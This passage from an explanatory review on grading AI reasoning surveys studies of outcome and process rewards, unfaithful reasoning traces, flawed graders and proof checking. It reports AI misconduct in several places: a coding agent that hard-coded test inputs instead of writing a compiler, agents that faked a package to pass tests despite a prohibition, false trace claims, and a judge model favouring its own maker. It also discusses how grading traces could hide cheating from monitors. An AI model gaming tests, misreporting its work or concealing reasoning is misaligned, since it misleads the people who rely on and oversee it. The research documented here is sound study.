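After the imitation stage, Kim and colleagues trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO. One version earned rewards only for the chosen move and the output format. The move reward was the estimated chance of winning after the move, from 0 to 1, and didn't depend on the reasoning trace. Another version also earned rewards for correct claims in the trace, a method they call verifiable process supervision.

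| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then both rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation, then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
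| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation, then both rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Outcome training more than doubled the accuracy of both models. But in the Llama-based model, it raised the win-rate error by 112% and cut consistency by 68% (the abstract gives 69%). In Qwen models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, consistency fell to about zero, although they found the best move in more than half of the positions.

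These figures probably exaggerate how false the traces became, because the scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. Leaving out a number makes a trace less useful, but it is less misleading than giving a wrong one. If the Llama-based model had left out the win rate for 59% of moves and stayed as accurate as before on the rest, its average error would have risen as much as it did. Kim and colleagues observed that the outcome-trained models often omitted win rates or gave nearly the same one for every move.

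Other claims were plainly false. One trace included a claim of a forced checkmate in ten moves and a winning chance above 99.99%, but no such checkmate existed.

The decline probably happened because the models could choose good moves without using the win rates they wrote down. When the team altered the order of the stated win rates, the outcome-trained model changed its final move in 41.5% of positions, compared with 93.6% for the model trained with both rewards.

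### Adding rewards for correct claims

The combined reward in the chess experiment is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where *r*ₖ is the score for one type of claim, *w*ₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the trace counts relative to the answer. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 points of the engine's, and the credit falls in a straight line to zero at 10 points. A missing claim gets nothing.

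The weights shifted during training towards the types of claim with the lowest scores, which kept the focus off claims that were already correct. The model soon learned to recognize checks, so the weight on those claims fell from about 0.14 to 0.05, while the weight on predicting the continuation rose to 0.24. The predicted continuations still improved only modestly, because they require looking several moves ahead.

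The process rewards did not reduce accuracy. They added only about 3% to the time per training step, because the team had run the engine on all the positions beforehand. But the method requires such an engine, or some other program that can check the intermediate claims.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where the arithmetic can also be checked. They measured how many of the calculations in each trace were correct and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

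| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In the third row, 37.9% of answers failed to match the trace, but only 24.0% were wrong. So for at least 13.9% of the problems, the model gave a right answer that its trace did not reach. In the pens problem, the trace would reach 92 and the model would then answer 90.

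In this table, the calculations improved slightly under outcome training, although the abstract describes them as getting worse. They did get worse in a version of the model without earlier training in reasoning, where the share of correct calculations fell from 66.9% to 61.8%.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures that need no engine. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the text of the trace, which is a narrower question than whether the text describes the computation inside the network. The researchers cut the trace off after *k* tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with *p*ₜ, the probability after the full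 trace of *T* tokens, and average over all the cuts:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \text{JS}(p,q) = H_b\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H_b(p) + H_b(q)}{2}.$$

*H*_b is the entropy of a yes/no event, and JS is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 in the first half of the trace and 0.9 in the second. JS is then about 0.53 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0 and the trace made no difference to the answer.

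The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether somebody else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and another model tries to recover it, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For the pens problem, a model could get 90 from "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6" without seeing the question, but not from "Multiply the boxes by the pens, then subtract", because the numbers are missing.

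Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. A trace could score well on both even if the model misread 12 boxes as 10 and carefully worked out an answer of 74.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small sudokus. During outcome training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, shortened its trace to the words "reasoning process here", which it copied from the instructions.

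*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for using the right format. Two versions first trained to imitate reasoning traces kept writing coherent ones, although a third gradually shortened them.

To find out whether such traces helped, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of their model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ones trained to reason. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the copies trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

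They then tried adding one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten cuts instead of one at every token. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR score by repeating the question in its trace, so they also calculated a stricter version that removes such repetition, and the improvement remained. But the added reward contains no information about how to solve the task, and accuracy didn't reliably improve where it had started near zero.

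Training the model to imitate a few traces from a stronger model before outcome training also helped. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, 64 traces raised CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy ended higher too, at roughly 50% to 63% instead of 30%.

### When outcome training improves the trace

The decline isn't universal. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the other 40 tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

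*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also reports better traces after reinforcement learning. Its very small models solved game puzzles by writing out sequences of moves. During training, the models came to choose better moves for themselves and predict better replies from the opponent, but they didn't learn to look further ahead. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) finds a better causal link between reasoning and answer in models trained with RLVR than in models trained to imitate other models' output.

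These results are compatible with the chess experiment if outcome training mainly improves the parts of the trace that the answer depends on. In the puzzles, the trace was the search for a move, so better sequences led to better answers. The win rates in the other chess traces were more like commentary, so the model could neglect them without choosing worse moves. This explanation also fits the theorem by Wen and colleagues, in which training favors sound reasoning only if it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

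### Training with few, wrong or missing answers

All of these experiments had a reliable way to score answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied training without one, or with very few problems. They used Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

In the scarce-data setting, models were trained repeatedly on as few as eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 training steps to come within 1% of its highest reward on eight mathematics problems, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters took 55 steps, but its score rose by only 10.8 points. The Llama model had apparently memorized the eight answers, whereas the Qwen model had learned something it could use on other problems.

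The researchers expected the models that memorized to write less varied solutions, but the Llama model's solutions were more varied. A model judge rated Llama's correct solutions to mathematics problems "faithful" much less often. In this study, a trace is faithful if it contains the information needed to justify the answer and is consistent with it. In science, nearly all the traces were faithful, and the models that generalized best had the most variety among their faithful traces.

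To study noisy rewards, the team replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. In most cases, results stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the key was wrong. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% was wrong. But at 50%, their results on graph puzzles were already worse, as were Llama's in mathematics and science. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed with the share of wrong answers, which suggests that Llama learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

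This tolerance has limits that the percentages don't show. Each model trained only on problems it had already solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so training could make existing abilities more reliable. An answer key with so many errors might be much less useful for teaching a model something it couldn't do at all.

The third setting had no answer key, so the model earned a proxy reward, either for agreeing with the majority of its own answers or for being confident in its output. Rewarding confidence eventually made performance collapse in every case. Rewarding agreement helped only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics. A model can earn the full reward for agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time.

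Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve a Llama model that had failed in all three settings by training copies of it to imitate either full reasoning traces or only final solutions for the same 43,500 problems. Only the traces led to substantial gains with scarce data and with majority voting. Adding training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before this step gave the best results in every setting, including the one with 70% wrong answers.

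Faithfulness and performance rose together, which supports the team's view that faithfulness matters for generalization. But imitating traces may also have taught the model new methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the performance gain came from faithfulness.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of how grading software by its tests can go wrong. A coding agent, a model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, was asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the inputs used in the tests. Such a program can pass every test whose input it recognizes, but it can't compile anything else.

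This is reward hacking, because the agent met the measure without doing the work. To estimate how common such failures are, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests for individual features, while a hidden set combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The score for reward hacking is

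$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Δ was often large. On tasks whose reference solution had more than 25,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 100 points, so that program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

A gap doesn't always mean cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of them tried to write a working program but couldn't get its parts to work together. However, a developer who sees only the visible tests can't tell such failures from cheating.

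Matter (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* by making the task impossible. The agents had to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. With no rule against it, they made a fake package in all 16 runs so that the tests would pass. When the instructions prohibited this, they still did it in 15 of 24 runs. In a separate set-up that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models cheated in none of 16 runs.

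These experiments tested finished agents and didn't train them. But if a developer used the same visible tests as the reward, the lookup table would get the same reward as a real compiler, and training would reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues detected the problem by running more tests, which is still outcome grading. In software, then, better outcome checks can sometimes catch problems that one might want a process check to catch.

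### When is the answer all that matters?

A poor trace may do no harm to someone who needs only the answer. The chess results partly support this, since the models trained on outcomes found the best move about as often as those with much better traces. Someone who asks for the prime factors of 1,001 can check them by multiplying, without reading how the model found them. A company can also do without good traces if it has measured a model's accuracy on thousands of similar cases and can tolerate the remaining errors.

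The reply is weaker when the user can't check the answer and uses the trace to decide whether to trust it. In the GSM8K experiment with imitation and outcome training, the trace didn't support the answer in 38% of problems, though the answer was often right. A sound trace would have given users a better basis for deciding. The reply doesn't apply when the trace is part of what the user wants. A chess student needs to know why a move is good, and a developer looking for the cause of a mistake needs to see where it happened.

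Poor traces matter even to a user who cares only about answers, because they can be a sign that the answers will be worse on unfamiliar problems. Rahman and colleagues' Llama model looked excellent on its eight training problems but learned little that helped with others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome training favors shortcuts whenever the training problems allow them, so models do well on familiar benchmarks but become unreliable when conditions change.

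Where the reply holds, it may be a reason to leave out the trace. On tasks where the trace had little effect on the answer, the model in Yu and colleagues' experiments did at least as well without reasoning. Answering directly is also faster, and it doesn't give users an explanation that had little to do with the result.

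## What can go wrong when the reasoning is graded?

The chess experiment could reward correct claims in the trace because an engine supplied the correct values. Few tasks have such a program, so developers who want to grade reasoning usually need people to label the steps or a model to judge them.

### Labeling steps without annotators

People judged about 800,000 steps for PRM800K, and specialist subjects would need scarcer and more expensive annotators. Researchers therefore looked for ways to label steps by computer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, Math-Shepherd, which needs only an answer key. As in the procedure Jia and colleagues analyzed, a model finishes a partial solution several times. A correct beginning can lead to the right answer, while a mistake should make the right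 answer hard to reach. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is the step's Q-value. Math-Shepherd used a "hard" label, which is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 if none is.

Luo and colleagues developed a faster method called OmegaPRM, which uses eight continuations for each estimate. The table gives invented results for the pens problem.

| Solution so far | Continuations that reach 90 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the last step true? |
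|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| 12 × 8 = 98 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 90 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the second row, two continuations correct the multiplication and reach 90, so the hard label marks the false line as correct. In the third row, the errors have cancelled and the model only has to repeat the 90 it has already written, so a false step gets the highest possible label of either kind.

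These labels are still outcome grades. Each step gets its own label, but the program computes it only from final answers and never checks whether the step is true.

The labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 5% of the time, even after a sound step. There is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail, which gives the sound step a label of 0. Now suppose the model repairs a false step in 10% of its continuations. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is right, which gives the false step a hard label of 1. With a stronger model that repairs the step in 30% of its continuations, that chance rises to 94%, so a better solver can produce worse labels.

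Soft labels reduce this problem, because a step that leads to the right answer 30% of the time scores lower than one that leads there 90% of the time. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels.

OmegaPRM saves computation by searching for the first mistake instead of testing every step. Suppose a solution has 16 steps and goes wrong at step 11. The method tests the first 8 steps and finds that some continuations succeed, so it searches the later steps. It then tests the first 12 steps (none succeed), the first 10 (some succeed) and the first 11 (none succeed). With 8 continuations per test, this takes 32 continuations instead of 128. OmegaPRM also reuses earlier continuations, and it produced 75 times as many labels as the older approach with the same computing budget. But if a single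 continuation happens to repair the mistake, the search moves past it to later steps.

Luo and colleagues report that automatic labels work well despite the noise. They used reward models to weight the votes of 64 solutions from Gemini Pro. On MATH-500, the reward model trained on OmegaPRM's labels reached 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for one trained on PRM800K. An unweighted majority vote reached 67.2%, so most of the paper's headline improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, comes from voting. The researchers measured success by the final answer, and labels that favor steps leading to right answers should do well on that measure whether or not they identify sound steps.

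The method also needs an answer key, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it would need changes to work on open-ended tasks. Anyone who chooses process grading because they have no answer key would still need people or another model to judge the steps.

### Flaws behind a right answer

When the answer is wrong, a cheap answer check is enough to reject the solution. A process grader adds most when the answer is right and the reasoning is not. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested graders on such solutions. They started with sound solutions to mathematics problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and introduced flaws that left the right answer in place. This gave them 1,001 flawed solutions, which they checked by hand. The pens problem can illustrate the four kinds of flaw:

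- **Missing premise:** the question no longer says how many pens someone removed, but the solution still subtracts 6.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** "96 − 6 = 90" comes before "12 × 8 = 96".
- **Missing reasoning:** the solution mentions 12 boxes of 8 pens and concludes that 90 remain, without the subtraction.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution claims that 90 pens must remain because 90 is the only number consistent with the situation.

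Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using written instructions and six graded examples. Any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. The nine models also graded sound solutions and flawed solutions with wrong answers. Human graders and models built for judging graded all three kinds.

| Grader | Sound, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Flawed, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
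| Nine reasoning models | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
| Four judging models | 79.3–89.8% | 69.5–93.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| People | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

Each of the nine reasoning models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. But OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, and GPT-5 detected 51.6%. The models also used more tokens to grade these solutions than to solve the problems.

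The 195 participants, all adults in the United States, each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, a gap of only 6.3 points. They spent less time grading than solving.

This comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than they are. People graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, whereas the models also graded solutions to harder problems, on which the models did worse. People also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, while no reasoning model marked down more than 9.5%, so stricter marking may explain part of people's success.

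Some of the flaws are also debatable. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, and the models did poorly too. If a reader can easily fill in the missing step, graders may reasonably disagree about whether leaving it out is a flaw. They could also disagree about one circular solution that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted. The problem was to find how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars. The solution asserted, with a lot of invented terminology, that the answer had to be 20. But it also said that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which checks the answer without deriving it, and a lenient teacher might accept that.

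There is stronger evidence that a right answer influences the grader. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added one to each final answer without changing the reasoning. The models changed their verdicts in 50% to 87% of cases. They were correct to reject the altered solutions, but the reasoning had been just as flawed when they accepted it. In many of the grading traces, the model solves the problem independently, finds that its answer matches the solution's, and then overlooks the flaw or invents a justification for it.

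Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal numbers, whether the model was treating a solution as valid. For flawed solutions that fooled one of the models, the estimate began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers causes this bias, but they didn't compare different kinds of training.

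All four judging models were worse at noticing flaws when the answer was right. Three were process reward models, which score every step, and the fourth gave one score to the whole solution. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model had the highest accuracy on both kinds of flawed solution, noticing 91% of the circular ones but only 49% of those with missing reasoning. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions.

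A step can be true by itself and still not follow from the steps before it. Sun and colleagues think process reward models may give too little weight to those earlier steps. They also suspect that automatic labels contribute to the problem. When a solution skips a step, a strong model continuing from there can often fill the gap and reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

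This weakness may be temporary. Claude Fable 5 detected 83.4% of the flaws behind right answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 78.9%, both far more than o1. Even a mediocre process grader can improve on an answer check, which would accept all 1,001 of these solutions. In the earlier example with 1,000 solutions and a shortcut that works 30% of the time, 100 sound and 270 unsound solutions have the right answer. If the 7-billion-parameter model graded them as accurately as it graded those in this study, it would accept about 79 sound and 87 unsound solutions. The probability that an accepted solution is sound would rise from 0.27 with the answer check to 0.48.

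That calculation assumes that flaws in ordinary solutions are as easy to notice as the constructed ones. It also applies only to choosing among existing solutions, because during training the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Graders outside mathematics

Most research on process graders uses mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether graders trained on mathematics can find errors in fields such as medicine or law. They collected sound and flawed solutions from several fields, with experts' notes on the errors, and tested five general-purpose models from late 2024 and early 2025. None was a process reward model, so the study shows how the difficulty of finding errors varies by field but doesn't measure how well training in mathematics transfers.

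The models had to say whether a piece of reasoning was flawed and then identify the error. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes. For most fields, Recchia and colleagues also scored human performance against the same notes, using a single expert except in surgery, where three clinicians voted.

| Field | What the grader judged | Experts' verdicts correct | Experts identified the same error | How the models compared |
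|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Answers to difficult exam questions | 57.7% | 34.4% | Almost all did better than the expert |
| Surgery | Sentences in an argument | 91.1% | 84.6% | Similar scores |
| Law | Sentences in an argument | 89.5% | 58.7% | Claude models identified errors best, o3-mini poorly |
| Lojban | Sentences in an argument | 92.3% | 86.7% | All did much worse |
| Code | Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% | The best were close to the experts |

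Mathematics and science had no human scores for comparison. In those subjects, the models missed some errors that a model that also had the correct solution could find.

Lojban is an invented language with a formal grammar, and each question was about which of two sentences was grammatical. The task is largely calculative, since a program can check the answer, but the models fell furthest behind the experts on it, possibly because they were unfamiliar with the language. A fixed standard therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can grade the reasoning.

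In medicine, the problem was the standard. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong. Even with internet access and about half an hour per question, practicing clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers excluded from the results the 97 of 319 questions for which neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Models that beat a single clinician on the remaining questions may still be poor graders.

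Experts also disagree about individual steps. At least two reviewers judged each sentence of the arguments about surgery, law and Lojban, and the researchers labeled a sentence ambiguous if exactly one reviewer objected to it. About 20% of the sentences in surgery and law were ambiguous, as were 16% in Lojban. The study left these sentences out of the scores, but a developer training a process reward model would have to decide how to label them.

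Two of the results resemble those from mathematics. When arguments about programs reached the right verdict for faulty reasons, experts identified the same error only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for faulty arguments in general, and the models' scores also fell. GPT-4o recognized flawed science solutions about as well as the best models but was much worse at explaining what was wrong with them, so a grader can give the correct grade without finding the error.

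Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are dated. The experts' disagreements are harder to dismiss, because they limit how good the labels can be. Fan and colleagues' outcome-trained graders improved greatly on mathematics but only slightly on tasks with search and software tools, which is another reason not to assume that skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks.

### Does the trace produce the answer?

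Even if a grader judges every step correctly, the steps may not have produced the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They ran this test once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The first test shows whether the model needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead to the answer even when the earlier steps are unreliable.

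Let *y* be the original answer, *s* the step, *s*′ the altered step, *C* the earlier steps and *C*′ the altered earlier steps. The score is the average of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

Suppose a model solves the pens problem and then writes a check, "90 + 6 = 96, and 96 ÷ 12 = 8". If altering the check lowers the probability of 90 only from 0.98 to 0.97, the check had little effect. But if the earlier numbers are wrong, an intact check might raise the probability of 90 from 0.10 to 0.30. The score is the average of these two changes, (0.01 + 0.20)/2 = 0.105.

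Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* summarizes the result as 30% to 60% of steps having minimal causal effect. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work.

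When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished traces, accuracy hardly changed, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average trace fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third, although the abstract reports 66%.

The percentages may overstate how much of a trace is useless. An early step can matter because it leads the model to write a useful later step, but the test can miss this because it makes the model answer immediately after the early step. If the model can't yet solve the problem, changing the step makes little difference to the probability of the right answer. This could partly explain why later steps had higher scores on average. Removing steps from a finished trace has a similar limitation, since the model may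 have written the remaining steps only because it had already written the removed ones.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. They accept that writing it improves a model's accuracy, but deny that users can rely on its meaning. Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace from a standard search algorithm and the resulting path, so a program could check whether any trace the model later wrote was valid. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the model's path was correct.

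The researchers then gave every maze in the training data a trace from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces found correct paths about as often as models trained on matching traces, and sometimes more often. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed irrelevant and matching traces. Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved accuracy further, but the traces remained almost entirely invalid. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the extra text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whatever the text means to a reader. Quanta Magazine reports a related result from 2024, in which models could use strings of dots in place of a readable trace.

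These experiments show that a trace can help without being meaningful. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which learn from human text before they learn to write traces, whereas the maze models could adapt to any consistent format. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also warned that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones, whose makers don't publish full traces.

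Training can also change how much the answer depends on the trace. In the chess experiment, the models trained with both rewards relied on their stated win rates much more than those trained on outcomes alone. Grading the steps may therefore make the answer depend more on the trace, as graders would like to assume it does.

A sound argument can also support an answer regardless of how the model found it. If a grader confirms that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 6 = 90, then 90 is right, even if the model had computed 90 before writing anything. The grade is then good evidence about this answer but weak evidence about whether the model will get the next one right, which matters more to a user who needs a reliable model.

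Kambhampati and colleagues advise verifying the solution itself rather than trusting it because the trace looks sensible. In one of their studies, participants who couldn't check the answers were more likely to accept them, including wrong ones, when they saw a trace or summary with the answer than when they saw the answer alone. Rewarding traces for sounding careful could make this worse, because the text could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But their advice is useful only when someone can verify the solution without the trace.

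### Rewarding traces and monitoring them

Some developers read traces, or have other models read them, to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Grading the traces can make them less informative for this, because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. Kambhampati and colleagues note that developers typically put no direct training pressure on the content of traces, and that other researchers have publicly urged companies to keep traces readable enough to monitor.

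A reasoning trace can become uninformative even when it is left out of the reward. In several of the experiments with outcome training, traces became false, empty or unrelated to the answer although nobody had penalized their content. Developers therefore have to weigh the damage from grading a trace against the damage from leaving it ungraded, but the experiments that rewarded traces measured accuracy and consistency, not whether a monitor could still detect misconduct.

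One partial solution is to grade the reasoning that the model presents in its answer. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, for example, write their analysis and final answer in separate channels. A developer could require an argument in the final answer, reward the argument for being sound, and leave the analysis ungraded. The model might still change its analysis to earn that reward, but it would have no direct incentive to make the analysis look good to a grader.

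## How is a proof graded, when the reasoning is the answer?

A grader who judges the argument in a model's final answer and ignores the trace treats the answer like a proof. Proving a given theorem is a calculative task, but its standard applies to every step, so a grader learns nothing from the last line alone. Every attempt to prove that two even numbers have an even sum ends by concluding that the sum is even, including the failed ones. This makes *q* equal to 1 in the Bayes calculation, so a matching conclusion doesn't change the odds that the reasoning is sound.

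### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the theorem about even numbers and its proof take three lines:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The four letters stand for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `ha` names the assumption that *a* is twice *m*, and `hb` names the assumption that *b* is twice *n*. The conclusion is that *a* + *b* is twice the sum of *m* and *n*. The last line is the proof, which rewrites the conclusion three times. `Nat.mul_add` is a rule from Lean's library for multiplying out brackets.

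| Rewrite | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| None yet | *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*) |
| `ha` | 2*m* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*) |
| `hb` | 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) |
| `Nat.mul_add` | 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*m* + 2*n* |

Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author leaves out `hb`, *b* never becomes 2*n* and Lean reports an error. The pens solution with cancelling errors would fail too, because Lean would reject "12 × 8 = 98" whatever came after it.

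The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof and returns a single yes or no, which a developer can use as a reward in the same way as the result of a set of software tests. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) points out that a proof assistant can reject an otherwise valid proof because of a minor error, where a human marker would take off a point.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers exclude negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. It will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* = 0 whenever *a* is at most *b*, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Somebody who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This takes a few seconds for the theorem about even numbers, but a research problem may depend on many definitions, and a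 mistake in any of them can change what the theorem states.

Lean can also accept a proof that doesn't establish the theorem if the author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof or adds a false assumption as an axiom. These cases are easier to catch because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose, so somebody has to read them to grade them. Petrov and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students that requires full proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams, or of the final stage of selection for them, wrote a marking scheme for each problem. Two of them independently graded each solution out of 7, and they saw only the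 finished solutions, not the reasoning traces.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. The original R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME, where only the final answer is graded, averaged 2.0 points. Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so the need for a proof explains only part of this drop. However, three of the four best models came out after the problems were public and may have been trained on them.

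Some of the mistakes look like habits from training on final answers. One problem asked for all positive integers *k* that make a certain expression an integer in every case. The model QwQ found that every even *k* does, but put only 2 in its answer box. Other models tested a few small cases and claimed the pattern held in general, which often earns full marks when only the answer counts. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answers to this training, which is plausible, though they didn't compare models trained differently.

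Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models presented their answers as correct solutions in all but two attempts. In those two, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Model judges could not replace the experts, even with the marking scheme and a verified solution to compare with. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. A developer who had used o3-mini's grades as a reward would mostly have rewarded flawed proofs presented as correct. Another judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts overall, but it gave OpenAI models' solutions 41.3% more points than its grading of other models' solutions would predict.

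### A grader whose criticisms get graded too

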